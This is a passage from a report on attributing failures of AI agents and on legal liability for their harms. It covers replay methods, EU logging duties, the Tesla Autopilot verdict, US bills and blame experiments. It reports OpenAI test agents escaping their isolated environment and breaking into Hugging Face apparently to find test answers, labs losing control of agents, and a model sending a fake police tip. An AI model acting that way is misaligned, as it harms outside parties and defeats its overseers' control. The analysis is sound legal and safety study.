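Tracing failures is difficult partly because experts disagree about which steps were at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first. Agreement can be much better. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement on the critical step was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, for customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding tasks that averaged 120.

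The definition of the faulty step can also determine who gets the blame. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive mistake on the night of the death was the triage system's ranking, because it was the earliest error whose correction would have saved the woman. If someone later in the process was supposed to catch the mistake, Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to the step where that party missed it, which makes the decisive mistake the nurse's. This may make sense for repairing software, since a checker that doesn't catch errors needs fixing. Applied to people, it would assign the failure to the supervisor without asking whether he had enough time or information to catch the error, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Applying either definition to the log would miss the developer's silence, because it happened months before the log begins.

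### Replaying a run

Most of these methods rely on reasoning about the log to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to its state just before the suspect step, change one thing, and run it again.

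Such tests can reveal influences that nobody would notice in a log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. Models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A provenance record should therefore include the source of each piece of text as well as its content.

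A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots at 24 points in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then compared the original run with restored copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

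The hospital should first replay the bed-finding agent's morning run unchanged and compare it with the original log, because getting the same result from five replays would not show that they were faithful. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, an exact replay may be impossible, and the hospital would have to compare many runs of each version. Re-running has so far improved accuracy only a little, raising the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 33% in tests by Chen and colleagues.

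### Linking an agent to its owner

A detailed log is little use to victims who can't find out whose agent harmed them. The matplotlib maintainer, for example, could not find this out at first. An agent identifier would link each running agent to a person or organisation accountable for it. Shapira and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, named agent identity as a priority when it announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

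A name alone is not enough, because anyone can type one. Shapira and colleagues found that people could impersonate an agent's owner, and they warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. A digital signature made with a secret key that the owner has registered would be much harder to fake, as long as the key is secure. The identifier would also have to distinguish between sessions, because if the same agent runs in forty hospitals, the investigator needs to know which session messaged the ward.

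*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* warns that an agent's decision may not be traceable to any particular human, because what the agent is designed to do effectively changes with each request. An identifier wouldn't solve that problem, because it would only establish who has to explain what happened, and the explanation might show that somebody else was at fault.

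### Logging and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A family that takes a year to find a lawyer could find that the hospital has deleted the log, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required the hospital to keep it longer.

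The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must record, among other things, who checked the result. A triage system's log has to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The hospital could argue that a list of rankings and times is enough, although that would not show what the nurse saw.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Leaseurope notes, but an amending law postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

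Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them in most cases, and within 10 days if someone has died. Medical devices have their own reporting rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement of the chapter that contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter and isn't postponed, but it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

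Reports are most useful when one body collects them. Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage system and each has one death like the woman's every four years. A regulator that received every report would see ten similar deaths a year, even though each hospital would see only an isolated death. But a hospital first has to recognise such a death as a possible AI incident, which is hard when only the developer knows about the flaw.

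### A model's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The model generates this text in the same way as its other output, and the text may leave out what caused the action, even though investigators may read it as an explanation.

Xu and Gao describe a run in which an agent declared that a book was ready to be placed somewhere, although it had not found the book. The benchmark's makers had caused the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step. An investigator who had only the agent's reasoning would probably conclude that the agent was confused, but one who also had its inputs could see the added instruction.

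Stated reasons can still help locate an error. When Xu and Gao removed the written reasoning from the logs, the accuracy of three untrained models fell from 56–59% to about 15% or less. But this means automated investigators depend heavily on the reasoning, so misleading reasoning would probably mislead them.

An investigator can test a stated reason with a replay. Suppose the bed-finding agent wrote that it chose a patient for early discharge because her blood tests were normal. If it still chooses her when the tests are abnormal, but stops choosing her when her record mentions a daughter who often complains, the blood tests did not drive the choice.

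### Who holds the records, and whose records they are

The developer and the hospital hold most of the evidence that could be used against them, and either could delete a log or avoid creating one. Liability law determines how far a court can make them hand over what they have. Logs can also be made harder to alter without detection. For example, the hospital could send a digital fingerprint of each night's log to an outside body, which would reveal any later change.

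A fingerprint can't show that a log was complete when the hospital made it. The snapshots in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment had identical fingerprints, but all of them lacked the same piece of information. It is therefore important to agree in advance on what a log must contain, and to treat a gap in a required record as a failure by whoever had to keep it.

More detailed records would often help the nurse. He looks careless if the log shows only that he accepted the ranking, whereas a log that also shows eleven patients waiting and no warning on the screen would support his defence. But managers could use the same log to time his every decision, and nurses who know the hospital is timing them may accept rankings even faster.

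Detailed logs also put patients' privacy at risk, since the inputs include their symptoms and medical history. The hospital could limit the harm by locking the detailed log and opening it only after an incident. That would work for a death on a particular night, but not for the gradual harms that also concern Hu and colleagues, such as a system slowly narrowing the choices people make. To detect gradual harms, Hu and colleagues propose monitoring whole populations and comparing people's choices with what they would have chosen without the system. This would require following many people over long periods, including many whom the system never harmed.

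## Legal liability for what AI systems do

A court can't order an AI system to compensate anyone, because the system isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Unless legislators adopt some form of AI personhood, the family of the woman who died in the waiting room has to sue the developer, the hospital or the nurse. The kind of claim the family brings determines what it has to prove.

### Four kinds of claim

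| Kind of claim | What the family must prove | Who could be liable for the death |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, causing harm of a foreseeable kind | The developer, the hospital or the nurse |
| Product liability | The product had a defect that caused the harm | The developer |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity is of a kind the rule covers, and it caused the harm | Probably nobody |
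| Liability for another's acts | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job | The hospital, for the nurse |

In a negligence case, the court treats the triage system as equipment and examines how people built, tested and used it. The family has to show what a careful developer would have done, which may require experts and access to the developer's records. The family must also show that such care would have made a difference, for example that the hospital would have acted on a warning.

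Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bolt, and is hard to find in software because every copy is identical. Many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design to establish a design defect, which here might be a system trained on more patients with unusual symptoms. The third kind, failure to warn, best fits the developer's silence. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all.

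Under product liability, which lawyers often call strict, proving a defect can be almost as hard as proving carelessness. A purer form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where whoever uses the explosives pays for the damage however careful they were. Ranking patients is unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous, since every emergency department has to do it somehow.

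Vicarious liability, or liability for another's acts, is the form of liability least suited to AI, because it requires an employee who committed a wrong. If a human bed manager carelessly presses a ward to send a patient home and the patient falls, the hospital owes compensation. If the bed-finding agent sends the same message, no employee has done anything wrong, and the patient has to prove that the hospital itself was careless or that the software was defective. The hospital could therefore reduce its liability for the same mistake by replacing a person with software.

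A court could close this loophole by treating the agent like an employee. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar comparison that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made at a Senate hearing. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of how OpenAI's agents attacked another company would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession. The comparison shows how much depends on the agent's legal status, but it doesn't establish that current law treats agents and employees alike.

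### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A defendant might try to use the system's lack of legal status to avoid liability, by arguing that the AI acted on its own and nobody else is responsible. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on the subject, recounts that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

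Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is preventive, as the committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

Those exceptions address an objection from industry. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read an earlier draft as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The enacted text expressly preserves such evidence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, stressed that the law would not make claims easier to prove.

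If the hospital case arose in California, the developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the triage system had ranked the patient by itself. It could still argue that the nurse would have ignored a warning, that nobody could have foreseen the flaw, or that the hospital was more at fault. The foreseeability argument would fail here because the developer knew about the flaw, but a developer that had tested carefully and found nothing could win a negligence case with it. The section therefore rules out a bad defense but doesn't close the responsibility gap, because a claimant still loses if every defendant was careful and no strict liability rule applies.

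### How a jury divided responsibility for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

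Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the victims' lawyers alleged two main defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, and it did not adequately check whether drivers were paying attention. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

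The amounts in the table combine these percentages with the damages that the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
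| **Tesla's total** | **$242.6 million** |

McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay his $86.4 million share. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

More than four fifths of the award is punitive, meant to punish Tesla and deter others. Tesla says that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million, or $172 million using the rounded figures in LAist's report. If the limit were instead three times the compensatory damages assigned to all parties, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

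The verdict still stands after Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to cancel the award or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

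Tesla has since had better results in other cases. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a case about a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash on confidential terms before it reached a jury, though the judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* notes that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading consumers about its cars' self-driving abilities. Because that case concerned what Tesla told buyers, it doesn't settle who pays after a crash.

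The jury set its percentages by judgment rather than calculation. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and Tesla would each score 1 if an attentive driver alone or a better design alone would have prevented the crash. A jury dividing damages needs shares that add up to 100%, so it must also judge how badly each party behaved. The civil verdict assigned fault to both parties, whereas the criminal case over Uber's crash in Tempe ended with a conviction only for the safety driver.

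The same percentages of fault can produce very different payments under different rules. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. Suppose a driver who was 67% at fault survived with losses of $10 million. Under a rule that only reduces compensation by the claimant's share of fault, he would recover $3.3 million from Tesla. In most states, according to Marquette Law School, he would recover nothing, because claimants who are mostly at fault are barred from compensation.

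The amount a victim recovers can also depend on whether each defendant owes only its own share. Suppose a court puts the family's loss in the hospital case at £300,000 and finds the developer 60% responsible, the hospital 30% and the nurse 10%. The hospital is liable for its nurse's share as well as its own, so it owes £120,000 and the developer owes £180,000. If the developer goes bankrupt, the family loses the £180,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything from any liable party, the hospital would have to pay the full £300,000 and try to recover the developer's share from the developer.

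### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks, agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a test. They accessed five customer datasets.

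The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, deliberately tested them without protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state claims the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

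OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". In August it acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls, and said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. After California sued in November, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

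Both accounts can be partly true, because an attack can be unprecedented and still be of a kind the company should have guarded against. If OpenAI had evidence in June that agents were leaving the test environment, it didn't need to foresee which company they would attack. If California can prove this allegation, it is stronger evidence than the total of 80 incidents, because any incidents after July don't show what OpenAI could have foreseen before then.

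OpenAI's point about other labs is a weak defence, though it is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement. If every lab had recognised the danger before July, that would make the attack more foreseeable. A common practice can also be careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a US appeals court held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It is not suing for negligence. It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

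### Why hacking law fits badly

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An OpenAI employee who personally broke into Hugging Face would almost certainly have known those facts. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to break in, and the agents can't be defendants.

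Showing that an agent had an apparent purpose and that a company controlled it does not settle whether the company is liable. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also quotes Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, who thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested focusing on people who create AI models to commit crimes, which would leave out careless companies.

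Some people compare the case with the Morris worm, a program that disabled much of the early internet in 1988. Its author, Robert Morris, had not meant to do so much damage, but a court convicted him under the same statute. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about the consequences, whereas OpenAI's staff apparently didn't intend even the entry.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against an AI agent that shops on Amazon's website for customers. Amazon had sued Perplexity, the company behind the agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court took this to mean a person, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered this person to be the customer who had given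 the agent the task.

This makes sense when a customer asks an agent to buy toilet paper on Amazon and it does so, but it is less helpful when the agent does something nobody requested. As Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes, the hard part is working out which person did the accessing. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI both built the agents and gave them their task, so there is no outside customer to consider, but intent is still missing.

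The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they could. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar incidents. Kajunju's argument is convincing about carelessness, because a company that repeats such a test without better safeguards is ignoring a known danger. It is less convincing about intent, because a company can know that a test might lead to a break-in without intending one, just as a delivery company can expect some crashes each year without intending them.

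*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The article also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. A person who knowingly sent a fake tip could face charges, but it is hard to see whom to charge if no person decided to send it.

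Weil is probably right about criminal liability. For compensation, the claim holds only in some cases, because a victim can still sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. Nobody would be liable if the company had been careful and no strict liability rule applied, or if the victim couldn't prove what went wrong inside the company.

### Regulators and bills in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, and he opposes the liability exemption that he says AI labs want. This policy can work only if existing law makes creators liable, and Weil doubts that it does.

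The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices without proving a crime, and it is applying that power to AI incidents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. A company that promised secure testing and didn't provide it may have deceived its customers, whatever its agents intended. But consumer protection law is an indirect way to deal with an attack on another company, because a lab that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception.

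Several bills would change liability more directly. One, the AI Agent Accountability Act proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking statute and make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

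The developer's condition would largely remove the problem of intent. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they could, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy wants executives to face prison. Negligence can already be a crime when someone dies, but sending an engineer to prison for a danger she honestly overlooked is much harder to justify than making her employer pay. Hawley's support for new AI rules also conflicts with the views of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

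*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for people who never used an AI system to sue its developer if the system harms them. The developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore cover the case that section 1714.46 leaves open, in which a careful developer could not have foreseen the harm.

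Two other bills would affect the hospital case in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective AI systems much as they sue over other products. According to a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The hospital did neither, so skipping its local test would not make it liable on those grounds. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that the bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and that a deployer that had to pay for a developer's fault could recover the money from the developer.

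Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, by contrast, would shield developers from some claims when licensed professionals use their products, PYMNTS reports. A triage nurse is licensed, so the developer might escape liability for the ranking. The rationale is that professionals can judge when to rely on a tool, which requires knowing what it gets wrong. A developer that hides a known flaw shouldn't qualify, because the nurse needs to know about the flaw to protect the patient.

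### A proposal based on dogs and wolves

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. Their framework considers how much risk a system poses and whether an identifiable person or organisation can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
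|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

Liability for AI systems could follow the way people treat animals. Owners would pay for the harm their systems do, whether those systems are fairly harmless, like Pomeranians, or more dangerous, like pit bulls, and the more dangerous ones would need closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate ownerless systems that pose little danger, like foxes, although someone who released a malicious model could still be liable. Dangerous ownerless systems would be like wolves, which medieval communities killed.

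The framework is useful because it separates how dangerous a system is from whether it has an owner. The hospital's triage system may be opaque, but like a pit bull, it plainly has someone who can answer for it, in this case both its developer and its operator.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong, because everyone knows whose agents these were, and a dog that escapes from a yard still has an owner. If companies could escape liability by losing control of their agents, they would benefit from their own carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker a better comparison, a tiger whose owner didn't lock the cage.

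Under traditional animal law, the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew that this dog was dangerous. Kajunju's argument about repeat incidents resembles the rule for dogs, under which an owner may not be strictly liable for a first, unexpected attack. A model that its developer is testing for hacking ability is closer to the tiger, because the developer already has reason to think it is dangerous.

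### Duties and compensation in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets duties but gives victims no right to compensation. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, test for accuracy, and tell deployers about known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may be dangerous. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report risks to the provider. A deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it.

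Once the postponed duties apply, the triage developer's silence would clearly breach them. The hospital's position is less clear, because no duty expressly requires it to test the system on its own past patients before using it.

In the EU, claims for compensation rely mainly on the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

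The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's duties can therefore help victims indirectly, but only once those duties apply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

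Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless a country has removed that defence. A manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. Suppose a careful developer missed the flaw because its test included too few patients with unusual symptoms. A larger study would have found it, so the developer would probably still be liable and the family compensated, even though no one was to blame.

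Under the Directive, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation, not $42.6 million, because a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes when a third party, such as a distracted driver, contributed to the harm. Tesla might have recovered part of this from McGee. The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The Directive omits

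- purely financial losses, such as those of someone whom a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses a loan
- discrimination and breaches of privacy
- damage to the product itself or to property used only for work.

Hugging Face could not use it, because it is a company and OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

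Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. People who want to revive the proposal point to the losses that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, for which victims have to rely on 27 different national laws. Opponents want the EU to see how the AI Act and the new product rules work first, and think a third set of rules would burden companies. A 2025 study for the Parliament by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini favoured strict liability for high-risk systems over the fault-based proposal.

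The case for a further law is strongest for claims against operators. A hospital isn't a manufacturer unless it modifies the triage system, so a family that blames the hospital still has to prove fault under national law. The withdrawn proposal would have made that easier. It would have helped less for an applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's software, because a presumption about causation doesn't create a right to recover financial losses where national law gives none.

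### The German ruling on Google's summaries

National law can sometimes fill these gaps. Google displays AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the summary for some searches that included words such as "scam" said that a publishing house and its subsidiary were known for dubious business practices. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable and temporarily prohibited it from repeating the false statements.

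Search engines often avoid liability for pages they only link to. But a German court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content because the false claims in them did not appear in the underlying search results, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. The court also noted that only Google could change the algorithm. It rejected Google's defence that users know such answers can be wrong and should check them, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports.

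The court was right to reject it. A reader who checks may avoid being misled, but the publishers, who lose the business, can't make every reader check. The hospital's developer could similarly argue that nurses know the rankings can be wrong. That argument would be stronger, since nurses have a professional duty to assess patients, but it would still fail for errors that the developer knew about and the nurse had no reason to suspect.

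The reasoning may not apply widely, because Google chose to publish the summaries under its own name, whereas an agent might send a false message that its operator never meant anyone to see. According to Security Management, Google has said it will appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

### Strict liability or fault

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. Its model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm those systems cause.

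Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no court would know about. Suppose the triage developer could spend £100,000 on a study of unusual symptoms that would prevent £250,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, it has a financial reason to run the study only if a court might later decide that a careful company would have done so, which is unlikely if nobody outside the company knows the study is possible. Under strict liability, the study saves the developer a net £150,000 whatever outsiders know.

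Defenders of fault-based liability reply that strict liability can discourage safer technology. In the earlier example, nurses ranking patients by hand endangered twelve patients a year, while the triage system endangered six. Suppose that each case costs £100,000 and that three of the nurses' twelve errors are careless.

| | Nurses, liable only for carelessness | System, strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
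| Total harm | £1.2 million | £600,000 |
| Compensation owed | £300,000 | £600,000 |

The system halves the harm but doubles the compensation. If the developer passes this cost on, a hospital that considers only its budget may keep ranking patients by hand. The problem comes from using different rules for people and machines. Making hospitals strictly liable for human errors too would solve it but be a much larger change to medical law.

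Requiring victims to prove a defect is a reasonable compromise for products like this. The developer pays only for harm that results when the system is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court could take into account that the system is safer than nurses overall and still find a defect in how it handles unusual heart attacks, particularly if the developer could easily have improved this. Victims would also need the EU's disclosure rules, because without them a defect may be as hard to prove as carelessness.

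Fault-based law also has an advantage when a case reaches trial, because the trial reveals what people did wrong, while a strictly liable company can pay and say nothing. But companies can also pay to avoid a trial over fault-based claims, as Tesla's confidential settlement shows.

The case for strict liability is stronger for dangerous experiments. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests, had not agreed to them and could not have inspected the safeguards. Strict liability would make the company running the experiment consider the risk to outsiders before starting, and it would not unfairly favour an older method, as it might in the hospital. But it needs to come with compulsory insurance, because if an experiment causes £5 billion of damage and the company is worth £1 billion, the victims bear the other £4 billion under either rule.

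## How people assign blame to AI systems

People can blame someone for a harm without that person deserving it. Even if everyone in a survey blamed a triage nurse for a patient's death in the waiting room, he might have done nothing wrong. But people act on these judgments. Jurors divide fault between the parties, voters decide whether to support new rules for AI companies, and families decide whom to sue. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, point out that manufacturers also set prices based partly on the liability they expect.

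### A story about a hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in the UK and US. In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Fifty people rated the AI and Brown from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and gave Brown 42 for causing them and 45 for blame. They also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the result.

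Two further experiments each had about 160 people. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. The third swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| What happened | AI: cause | AI: blame | Brown: cause | Brown: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack and the AI does it | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
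| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hack and Brown does it | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

Letting the AI choose the means raised its blame by 27 points and lowered Brown's by 37. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. People also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. Brown received 87 points of blame for obeying an order to hack the bank, while the AI received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order.

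### Adding the developer

The fourth experiment, again with about 160 people, added the company that built the system. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the company had found in testing that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown only asked for money and then went grocery shopping, and the company had not done enough safety testing.

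| | AI: blame | Brown: blame | Developer: blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack; the developer ignored its test results | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money; the developer skipped tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |

People blamed the developer about as much for skipping tests as for ignoring test results, although they thought the harm was much more foreseeable when the developer had the results.

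Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second experiment. When Brown had only asked for money, the developer's presence lowered his cause rating from 51 to 38 and his blame rating from 50 to 36, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. When he had ordered the hack, neither his cause and blame ratings nor the AI's changed significantly. They conclude that adding a person to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

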